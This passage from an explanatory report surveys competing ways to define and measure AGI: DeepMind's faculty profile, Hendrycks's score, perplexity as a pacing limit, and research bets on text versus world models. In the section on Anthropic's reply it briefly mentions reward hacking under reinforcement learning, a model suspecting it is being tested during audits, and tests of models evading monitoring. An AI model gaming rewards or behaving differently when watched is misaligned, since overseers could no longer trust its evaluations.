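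Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, disagrees with both men. He told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also objected that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are a small part of what people can do. Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, and one such failure would refute a claim that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities, but not a claim based on the charter. A system could outperform people at most paid work and still be unable to do something every child finds easy, as long as few people are paid to do it.

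Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks the question is badly posed. Like Fletcher and Khan, she asks which humans a system has to beat, and she also asks with which tools. She objects to the charter's wording because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and because the wording leaves out abilities such as care and ethical judgement. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by.

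Her argument supports suspending judgement better than it supports a no, because if nothing can show that Astra is AGI, nothing can rule it out either. One can also set the general term aside and check a system against one definition at a time, accepting that definition's flaws. For the charter's definition, the best available figure is the 21 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. On the podcast *Sources*, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" at about the time he was forecasting its arrival.

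## Tests and scales proposed to measure the distance

If AGI is as poorly defined as Altman says, one remedy is to measure something more definite. Ordinary benchmarks have not met this need, partly because they stop being useful once models score near the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 per cent without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the score. Readers could mistake scores that level off near this limit for a sign that AGI is close, when the test can no longer measure further progress.

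Since late 2024, researchers have proposed several measures that should last longer, but disagree about what to measure and how to combine many results into one verdict.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's 2023 levels came without a benchmark. The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 is a plan for building one. It starts from a list of mental abilities taken from psychology and neuroscience:

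| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the surroundings |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters for the task |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
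| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses, switching between ideas |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular domain |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding suitably |

The last two combine several of the others. The list concerns what a system accomplishes and leaves the mechanism open. If a model remembers a customer's complaint for a month, it does not matter whether the memory is stored in its weights or in written notes. Brockman took this position in defending Astra.

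Testing has three steps. In the first, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. These tasks have to meet five requirements. Each should target one ability, so that a failure shows what is wrong. The tasks should be held out (kept private), because a model that has seen the answers in training may only repeat them. A third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Difficulty should range from things people find easy to the limits of human ability. The format should also vary, since a system may do well at multiple choice but badly when it has to write the answer itself.

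In the second step, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. They chose adults with schooling because most real work depends on abilities that develop late and need education. For specialized work, this standard is easier to meet than the 2023 levels' comparison with skilled adults, since the median adult with a diploma can't write much code.

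The third step produces a profile showing the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that scores below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on every faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches nearly anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no sample covers the full range of human ability. They illustrate these cases with hypothetical systems and don't name a score that would count as AGI.

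When Burnell and colleagues published their plan, much of it could not be carried out. Good tests existed for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but there were large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests were public, so models could have trained on them. At the launch, Burnell and colleagues explained that Google was announcing a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

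New tests may still lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure the abilities they are named after. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good short-term memory in general, because such abilities tend to go together in people. A text file can hold a million digits but has no other mental abilities. An AI model falls somewhere between the two, and only further tests can show where.

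Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness and its tools, because companies rarely disclose enough for anyone to isolate the model. They admit that this resembles saying a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. At a minimum, they would give the human sample the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. A change of harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7 to nearly 100 per cent.

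The ten faculties do not include creativity, because Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate it and score it objectively. The framework does cover some components of creativity, such as flexible thinking and background knowledge. So a system could get top scores on every faculty in Google DeepMind's profile without making clear whether it could pass Hassabis's Einstein test.

### A score out of a hundred

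*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, proposes a numerical score for progress toward AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches an educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its structure comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

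| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The 2025 total is a poor basis for forecasting when AGI will arrive. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so at the same rate the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, and AGI would arrive early in 2029. But reading and mathematics supplied 10 of the 30 points gained and had already reached their maximum scores. GPT-5 gained nothing in storage, retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Both models are now well out of date, and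 later ones may have filled some of these gaps.

The equal weights have drawn most of the criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing new memories. It would still earn nine points towards AGI for its speed, although it forgets everything between sessions. GPT-5 did score zero on storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean and proposes a measure that rewards balance, so that strength in one domain can't make up for failure in another.

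The scores also depend on how the domains are divided. Storage and retrieval, which are one faculty in Google DeepMind's list, could be combined into one domain called long-term memory. GPT-5 would then score 2 out of 10 for memory. Without any change to the model, its average would rise from 57 per cent over ten domains to 61 per cent over nine, and its lowest score would rise from zero to 20 per cent.

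### Average and minimum

Google DeepMind's profile avoids a total, but readers will want one. Take a system at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 10th on the other. Its average is

(9 × 95 + 10) / 10 = 86.5,

and its minimum is 10. A headline could truthfully report that it beats 86.5 per cent of adults on average. Another could report that it has one ability in which nine adults out of ten do better.

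Both numbers are valid, but they suit different definitions of AGI. Legg's minimal AGI requires every faculty to reach a typical human level, so the minimum is the relevant number, and this system fails with a minimum of 10. Hassabis's standard also depends on the minimum, but it includes the rarest human abilities, which sets the bar so high that a sample of ordinary adults could hardly measure it.

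A system can have gaps and still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires it to outperform people only at most economically valuable work. Suppose the weak faculty is social cognition, and jobs that depend on it make up a third of the economy by value. The system might outperform people at the other two-thirds and meet the definition if it also worked autonomously. If the weak faculty is learning, the system would do worse at nearly every job and probably fail to meet the definition, even though its average is 86.5 in both cases. Applying the definition would therefore require an average that weights each faculty by the work that depends on it, and nobody has those weights. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical tasks.

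The average also depends on the unit. If a system scores at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 10th on one, its average percentile is 86.5. If the same scores are converted to standard deviations on a bell curve, their average is 1.35 above the mean, which is the 91st percentile. The minimum doesn't have this problem, because the weakest faculty stays the weakest in any unit that preserves the order.

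Judging a system by its lowest score across the ten faculties also makes the result sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is exactly at the human median on all ten, and each test is equally likely to score it too high or too low, independently of the others. All ten scores will be at or above the median only once in 1,024 attempts. Anyone who uses the minimum therefore has to allow for measurement error, which Burnell and colleagues want testers to report with every score. Most people would fail as well. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one adult in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. They are related, so the real share is larger, but many competent adults must still be below the median on at least one. A system that passed would match the typical level on each faculty, but its abilities would be more even than a typical person's.

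### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

A third way to sum up is to count passes. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write lively short biographies without making things up;
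- pick up the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description;
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

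Brundage wins if AI completes eight of the tasks. Seven of them call for ordinary understanding or professional skill, so eight passes must include at least one exceptionally rare achievement. Hardly anyone could do that and also write the code and the legal briefs. Eight passes would therefore be strong evidence of general intelligence, but seven would be weak evidence against it, because a machine could equal an educated adult at everything without ever winning a Pulitzer.

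Some of the tasks already look close to being achieved. Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours, though the task covers any proof. It also learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 quickly, though commercial video games are much bigger. It is harder to say how close AI is to writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, and the answer may depend on who is judging.

It also doesn't matter to the pass mark which two tasks a system fails. Few people would be troubled if it failed the Oscar and Pulitzer tasks. A system that failed to follow the film and the novel but passed everything else would have a very strange mind, yet Brundage would still win the bet. A profile of its abilities would show that weakness, but the count of passes hides it. The bet's advantages are that people care about the tasks and can understand what a pass means without accepting a theory of mental faculties.

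### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a scale that did not include human faculties. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "could give us a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

Suppose a model has to predict each word of a four-word sentence. It gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product, 1/256, is the probability the model gave to the whole sentence. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model did as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

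OpenAI reports the logarithm, also known as the loss. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ it is

−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*,

or 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Real models predict tokens, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word.

Companies measure log-perplexity after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning (RL) that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three very strong internal models"). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 47 per cent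 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which does original mathematics.

Pachocki argues that new abilities have kept appearing as this number fell. GPT-3.5 could converse, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. He writes that groundbreaking mathematics began to appear when OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to pass each one only when they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman's later post, on 30 November, called perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of model IQ.

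Comparing perplexity to IQ overstates what perplexity can measure. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and nobody knows what value would correspond to AGI. The lowest possible value is also unknown, because part of any text is unpredictable, and Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his proposal. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen by 0.258 since GPT-3.5. That is 66 per cent of the distance from GPT-3.5 to the floor if the floor is 0.6, and 37 per cent if it is 0.3. Neither floor would correspond to AGI. Pachocki also expects small gains to matter more as models near the floor, so most of the interesting changes could come near the end of the decline.

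Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but doubted that the drop to 0.76 caused the burst of mathematics, since everything about these models improves over time. He also noted how little the measure changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. If the measure is read as a distance to general intelligence, OpenAI made little progress during the period when reasoning models and agents arrived. Hendrycks's score more than doubled over much of the same period.

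Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose another model splits the four-word sentence into two long tokens and also gives the whole sentence a probability of 1/256. Its perplexity is the square root of 256, or 16, even though it predicted the sentence as well as the first model did. Measuring per byte of text would remove the discrepancy. Microsoft didn't need to do this because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

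### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, used a headline in which Anthropic declares that OpenAI's speed limit "Won't Work". Kaplan's introduction is milder, calling loss an excellent research tool and presenting the drawbacks as problems that a complete system of limits would have to mitigate.

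His first objection is that loss misses whatever RL adds. He compared it with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
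| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses were measured on different data and in different units, so Claude's lower numbers don't mean it predicts better. The pattern within each company is clear. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Much of that gain came from RL, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

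Pachocki had conceded this point in principle, writing that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. He sees pretraining as creating abilities and later training as drawing them out. On that view, o3's abilities were already latent in something like GPT-4o, and perplexity measures how much there is to draw out. He may be right, but in 2024 nobody could have told how much that was from the figure 0.904. Kaplan, whom Faisal quotes, says that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A falling loss therefore helps in judging how near AGI is, but a flat one is nearly useless. METR found the relationship unstable in the other direction too. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability scores.

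Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make perplexity look worse to stay within a limit. They could change how training winds down, or add a second objective alongside prediction. Customers don't choose models by perplexity, so this would do almost no commercial harm, whereas a company that wanted a worse capability score would have to spoil its product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text that contains one, because it gives that text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick that crude but might miss subtler ones. A company that instead wanted to look close to AGI might report results on text its model happens to predict well.

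The third objection concerns safety more than measurement. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will rely more on RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour in automated audits, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. Larsen and colleagues agree that a cap would leave RL unrestricted, and think further RL may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour a cap as part of a wider set of limits.

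Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would also track a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He considers total training compute a worse guide to capability than loss, although California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

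### Scales that assume a definition

Anyone who builds a test of general intelligence must first decide which abilities to include. Hendrycks and his co-authors started from a psychological model with 16 broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). That model includes smell and touch. Google DeepMind's list leaves out smell and touch for now but counts control of a body as part of generation. It treats speed separately, whereas speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks's total. Without speed, GPT-5's average score on Hendrycks's other nine domains is 60 per cent.

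A deeper objection is that using a scale of human faculties to measure AGI assumes that AGI requires a mind with roughly the parts of a human one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work instead. If a machine could run a haulage firm at a profit without anything psychologists would recognize as attention, the work would count under the charter's definition, but Google DeepMind's profile would show a serious weakness. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human thinking may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will develop abilities missing from the list. Legg is one of them, so their profile unsurprisingly suits his definition of AGI better than OpenAI's. A company that scored well on its own scale would have shown progress towards intelligence as it defines the term, but a critic who defines it differently could accept every score and remain unconvinced.

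A disputed scale can still settle narrower arguments. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines several families of AGI definition and credits the psychometric kind with fixing its domains in advance. If a system scores zero on long-term memory, nobody can drop that domain without the change being visible. The paper also finds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it, which matters for claims about AGI. Because the definition is written down, critics can point to this gap and its writers can fix it. Brockman's "AGI era" came with no domains or threshold, so critics had to supply their own before they could argue with it.

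How conclusive a scale's results are also depends on who controls the test. Burnell and colleagues ask for private tasks and an independent auditor, which would let outsiders trust a result they can't reproduce. OpenAI's perplexity figures also come from private data, in this case its own code, but OpenAI measured them itself. Kaplan could still use the figures to show that a cap would stop the wrong model, and Microsoft could add a model of its own because OpenAI gave it access to the data. Everyone else has to take the figures on trust because they can't see the code.

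## The choice of research direction as evidence about the route

Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, but they can see much of the research the company funds. Some readers treat those funding choices as better evidence than anything a laboratory publishes. They argue that people inside a leading company have seen unreleased models and failed experiments, and that they put money and computing power where they expect results. On this view, the company's decision to back one line of research and drop another is evidence about which route leads to AGI.

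Even if a company's choice of research direction is good evidence about the route to general intelligence, it doesn't show how much work remains, which could be a great deal.

### OpenAI's bet on text models

When OpenAI launched its second video generator in September 2025, it presented video as serious research as well as entertainment. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), systems that simulate the world would be "critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world". Six months later the company announced it was giving up the product, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports, and Sora closed on 26 April 2026.

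Brockman explained the decision to Kantrowitz that spring. He said the Sora and GPT models were different branches of the "tech tree", built in very different ways, and that OpenAI would find it very hard to pursue both. He also said that text models would go all the way to AGI. OpenAI was well placed to compare the two because it had built prominent models of both kinds.

But Brockman also said that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He described the choice as a matter of "sequencing and timing" and denied that it was about the relative importance of the two branches. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

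Most commentators preferred a commercial explanation. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, wrote that Sora seemed to have used massive computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it lagged behind its competitors. The Week's *OpenAI: Ending its AI video feature* gives an estimate that a ten-second video cost 2,000 times as much as a text answer. A company in that position might drop video regardless of its views on AGI.

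How much the closure reveals therefore depends on how likely it was anyway. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that OpenAI privately believes text models are enough for AGI, and then learns that it has dropped video:

| Situation | Chance of dropping video if OpenAI believes text is enough | Chance if it has doubts | Outsider's new estimate that OpenAI believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce and video loses money | 90% | 70% | 56% |
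| Chips are plentiful and video makes money | 50% | 5% | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but OpenAI was clearly in something like the first situation. The last column also covers only what OpenAI believes. If OpenAI is right about such questions three times out of four, the outsider's confidence that text models really are enough rises from 50 per cent to 53 per cent in the first situation and to 70 per cent in the second.

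OpenAI's decision favoured a shared model design over a separate one more than it favoured text over images. The company kept image generation because ChatGPT's image generator uses the GPT architecture, and Brockman said the same of speech. By "text models" he meant one family of models that handles many kinds of data. OpenAI also kept the Sora research team, which a spokesperson told Axios would continue to work on world simulation for robotics.

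A company that closes a product may still value the ability behind it. Bug's *Voditelj Sore napušta OpenAI* ("Head of Sora leaves OpenAI") reports that OpenAI was also shutting Prism, a workspace for scientists, and dispersing its AI-for-science team among other research groups. OpenAI still appeared to value scientific discovery, since Brockman had just cited a physics result as a reason to double down on GPT, and Prism's features were moving into Codex.

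In October 2026, The Information published *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. Anyone who took the closure as evidence for text models ought to count a revival as evidence against them. A revival is less surprising if OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it was short of chips, since a company can return to a side project once it has more chips.

### World models at Google DeepMind

A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to someone's actions. With Google DeepMind's Genie models, a user types a description of a place and then moves around in it while the model generates each new frame. Google also hopes to put AI agents in these places.

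In PC Gamer's *'You've got basically one AI playing in the mind of another AI'*, Hassabis called agent-based systems, which complete whole tasks, "obviously the way to get to AGI". Agents improve by acting and seeing what happens, but a robot practising in a real kitchen learns slowly and breaks things. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Genie 3* proposes training agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments instead.

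When Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, they called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", which is a claim about a type of research. The Express Tribune's *Google's Genie 3 brings AI closer to AGI with realistic world-building* turned it into a claim about one release. Google used almost the same phrase when it launched Genie 4 in October 2026. Because the description fits both launches, it can't be used to measure how much nearer AGI came in the 14 months between them.

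Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had credited Genie 3 with "a few minutes", so the two figures for Genie 3 may measure different things. Two minutes is too short for an agent to learn to boil an egg. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* adds that objects sometimes change or vanish, and that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could become very good at problems that don't exist outside the simulation. Genie 4 is still a research preview, and it may be useful soonest in game design.

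Genie 4 depends on language models, so Google's agenda doesn't show that it favors a different route from OpenAI's. Gemini plans the steps of a scene and checks the frames. Google is developing both branches and joining them, which a company with more money and chips can do. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of which branch it would keep if it could afford only one.

The two companies also define AGI differently. Google's *Project Genie* says that AGI requires systems that can navigate the diversity of the real world. That follows if AGI includes physical skill, as it does for Hassabis, but not from the definition in OpenAI's charter, which a system without a body could satisfy. Brockman could therefore be right that text models lead to AGI as OpenAI defines it, and Hassabis could be right that AGI as he defines it needs a world model.

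### LeCun's wager

Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and led AI research at Meta for 12 years. He decided to leave in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. He thinks large language models are useful but will never reach real intelligence. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he argues a young child learns more about how things work just by looking around than any chatbot can from everything written on the internet.

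LeCun's design for world models, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), introduced in 2022, converts its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, whereas Genie has to draw every frame. If a glass slides off a table, such a system is meant to predict that the glass will hit the floor and probably break, but not the shape of each splinter, which is unpredictable. LeCun hopes that a machine could use these summaries to plan, by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best.

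LeCun's argument from how children learn is weaker than it sounds. Blind children develop general intelligence without any visual data, so a huge stream of video can't be essential. They do still touch things, move about and learn what their actions lead to, and a defender of LeCun would say that language models lack this interaction.

Investors gave AMI $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. OpenAI's latest round came to more than $120 billion, over a hundred times as much. Neither sum is a reliable measure of which route informed people think leads to AGI. AMI's funding might suggest that its investors disagree with Brockman, but someone who gives AMI a one-in-twenty chance might still invest if success would pay back a hundredfold. Nvidia, one of AMI's backers, also sells the chips that train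 language models, so it profits from either route. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. If he was right, the label on an agenda has become less informative too.

AMI hasn't yet produced results that could settle the matter. LeBrun warned at the start that the company would begin with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months. In September 2026 its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. The chipmaker AMD has bought another leading company in the field, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, for $8.2 billion.

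LeCun's departure casts doubt on the idea that insiders know the route. Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, thinks language models have brought superintelligence within sight. Both men have worked inside Meta, though LeCun left before the strongest models of 2026 existed, and they disagree completely. Anyone who treated Meta's research agenda as inside information would have drawn one conclusion or the other depending on who was in charge.

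Fletcher and Khan regard today's leading models as products of particular histories, business models and infrastructure, and ask what the abandoned alternatives might have become. As they would expect, OpenAI's choice to build another GPT partly reflects where the company started. It already had the staff, software and customers for GPT, so the next GPT was cheaper to build than an equally promising rival design would have been.

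### Four pathways that start from AGI

*From AGI to ASI* appeared in June 2026 and looks, from its list of pathways, like a statement of which route Google DeepMind favours. All 14 of its writers worked at Google DeepMind, and Legg is one of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, name four ways in which AI might continue to improve:

- scaling up AGI systems;
- a shift to a new paradigm;
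- large collectives of AI agents that together are more intelligent than any member;
- recursive self-improvement.

All four routes begin after AGI exists and lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the paper informally describes as a system more capable than large organizations of people. Genewein and colleagues set aside the question of when AGI will arrive, so it is a misreading to present "scaling" from the list as Google DeepMind's route to AGI. The four routes can also happen at the same time, so the list does not present a choice between them.

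Genewein and colleagues write that the likely architecture of AGI is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". They also allow that progress under the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

The paper's arithmetic is useful for the dispute over scaling. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. Over a decade, that would be a factor of ten billion. But this is a trend in the inputs to AI, and the paper leaves open how much ability they produce. Ability would grow tenfold a year if it rose in proportion to effective compute, but by a fixed amount a year if each equal gain took ten times as much compute as the last.

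Even if the current route stops short of AGI and spending stops growing, abilities that only a few laboratories can now afford to use would become widely available. By the paper's estimate, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### Gato and the claim that only scale remained

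DeepMind had been through this argument before. In May 2022 it released Gato, a single neural network that could hold a conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into one stream of tokens and learned from recorded examples to predict what came next. It had 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

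Nando de Freitas, one of the researchers who built Gato, wrote on Twitter that it was all about scale now and that the game was over. The Independent ran the headline "Google's DeepMind says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI". The headline attributed one employee's opinion to the company, and his post had also listed better memory and new kinds of data among the things still to improve. ZDNet called Gato mediocre, and MIT Technology Review complained that the hype had missed what was interesting about it, its ability to learn many tasks at once without forgetting earlier ones.

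The chatbot boom began six months later with ChatGPT, which learned mainly from text and did not control robots. When Morris and colleagues listed examples of general systems in 2023, they left out Gato, although their company had built it.

De Freitas was right about more than his critics allowed. Models did become far more capable as they grew, and Brockman's single family of models for text, speech and images is close to the idea behind Gato. But besides growth, reasoning models needed a new use of reinforcement learning, and useful agents needed tools and ways to keep notes. The robotics half of Gato fared worst. Four years later, Google DeepMind was still building simulated worlds to give robots enough practice.

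### The first-step objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s onwards, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating every improvement as a step along a continuum that ends in full intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the objection to deep learning, arguing that success at a narrow task need not be a step towards general intelligence.

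TechRadar made the same point about Genie 4, writing that demonstrating a promising research approach is "far from showing that the approach will produce AGI". Calling something a "stepping stone" assumes that further steps exist and that they lead to AGI.

The objection is correct but limited. The monkey gains height with every branch whether or not trees reach the moon, so gaining height isn't evidence that its tree does. Similarly, we would expect a year of better language models whether they lead to AGI or stop short of it.

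But Stuart Dreyfus's comparison works because we know roughly how tall trees grow, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for language models. The objection gives no reason to think they will fall short. It also loses force when a critic has named a specific limit. If a critic says that language models can't do something because of how they work, and a later model does it, the result counts against the critic's account of the limits in a way that a slightly better score on an old benchmark doesn't.

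### Marcus and the case against scaling

Marcus, who says he wrote about limits of this kind in 1998, argues that neural networks do well on material like their training data but often fail outside it. R&D World contrasted Brockman's bet on a single architecture with a keynote Marcus gave at the Royal Society in October 2025. In the keynote, Marcus said that scaling laws, which describe how models regularly improve with more data and computing power, are observations like Moore's law, which eventually ran out. He thought the trend was already fading, because Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and GPT-5 was "just okay".

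Marcus also rejects reliance on a single architecture. He says the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a specialized model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. For reasoning, he wants neurosymbolic hybrids, in which a neural network recognizes patterns while conventional, rule-based software does the planning. He also backs world models in *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, so his agenda partly overlaps with LeCun's.

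Marcus's evidence includes an experiment from Tufts University, which he describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The researchers gave robot-control systems the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. Two of the systems were vision-language-action models, which are related to language models but also produce movements, and one was a hybrid with a symbolic planner.

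| | Three blocks | Four blocks, not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 95% | 78% |
| Best vision-language-action model | 34% | 0% |

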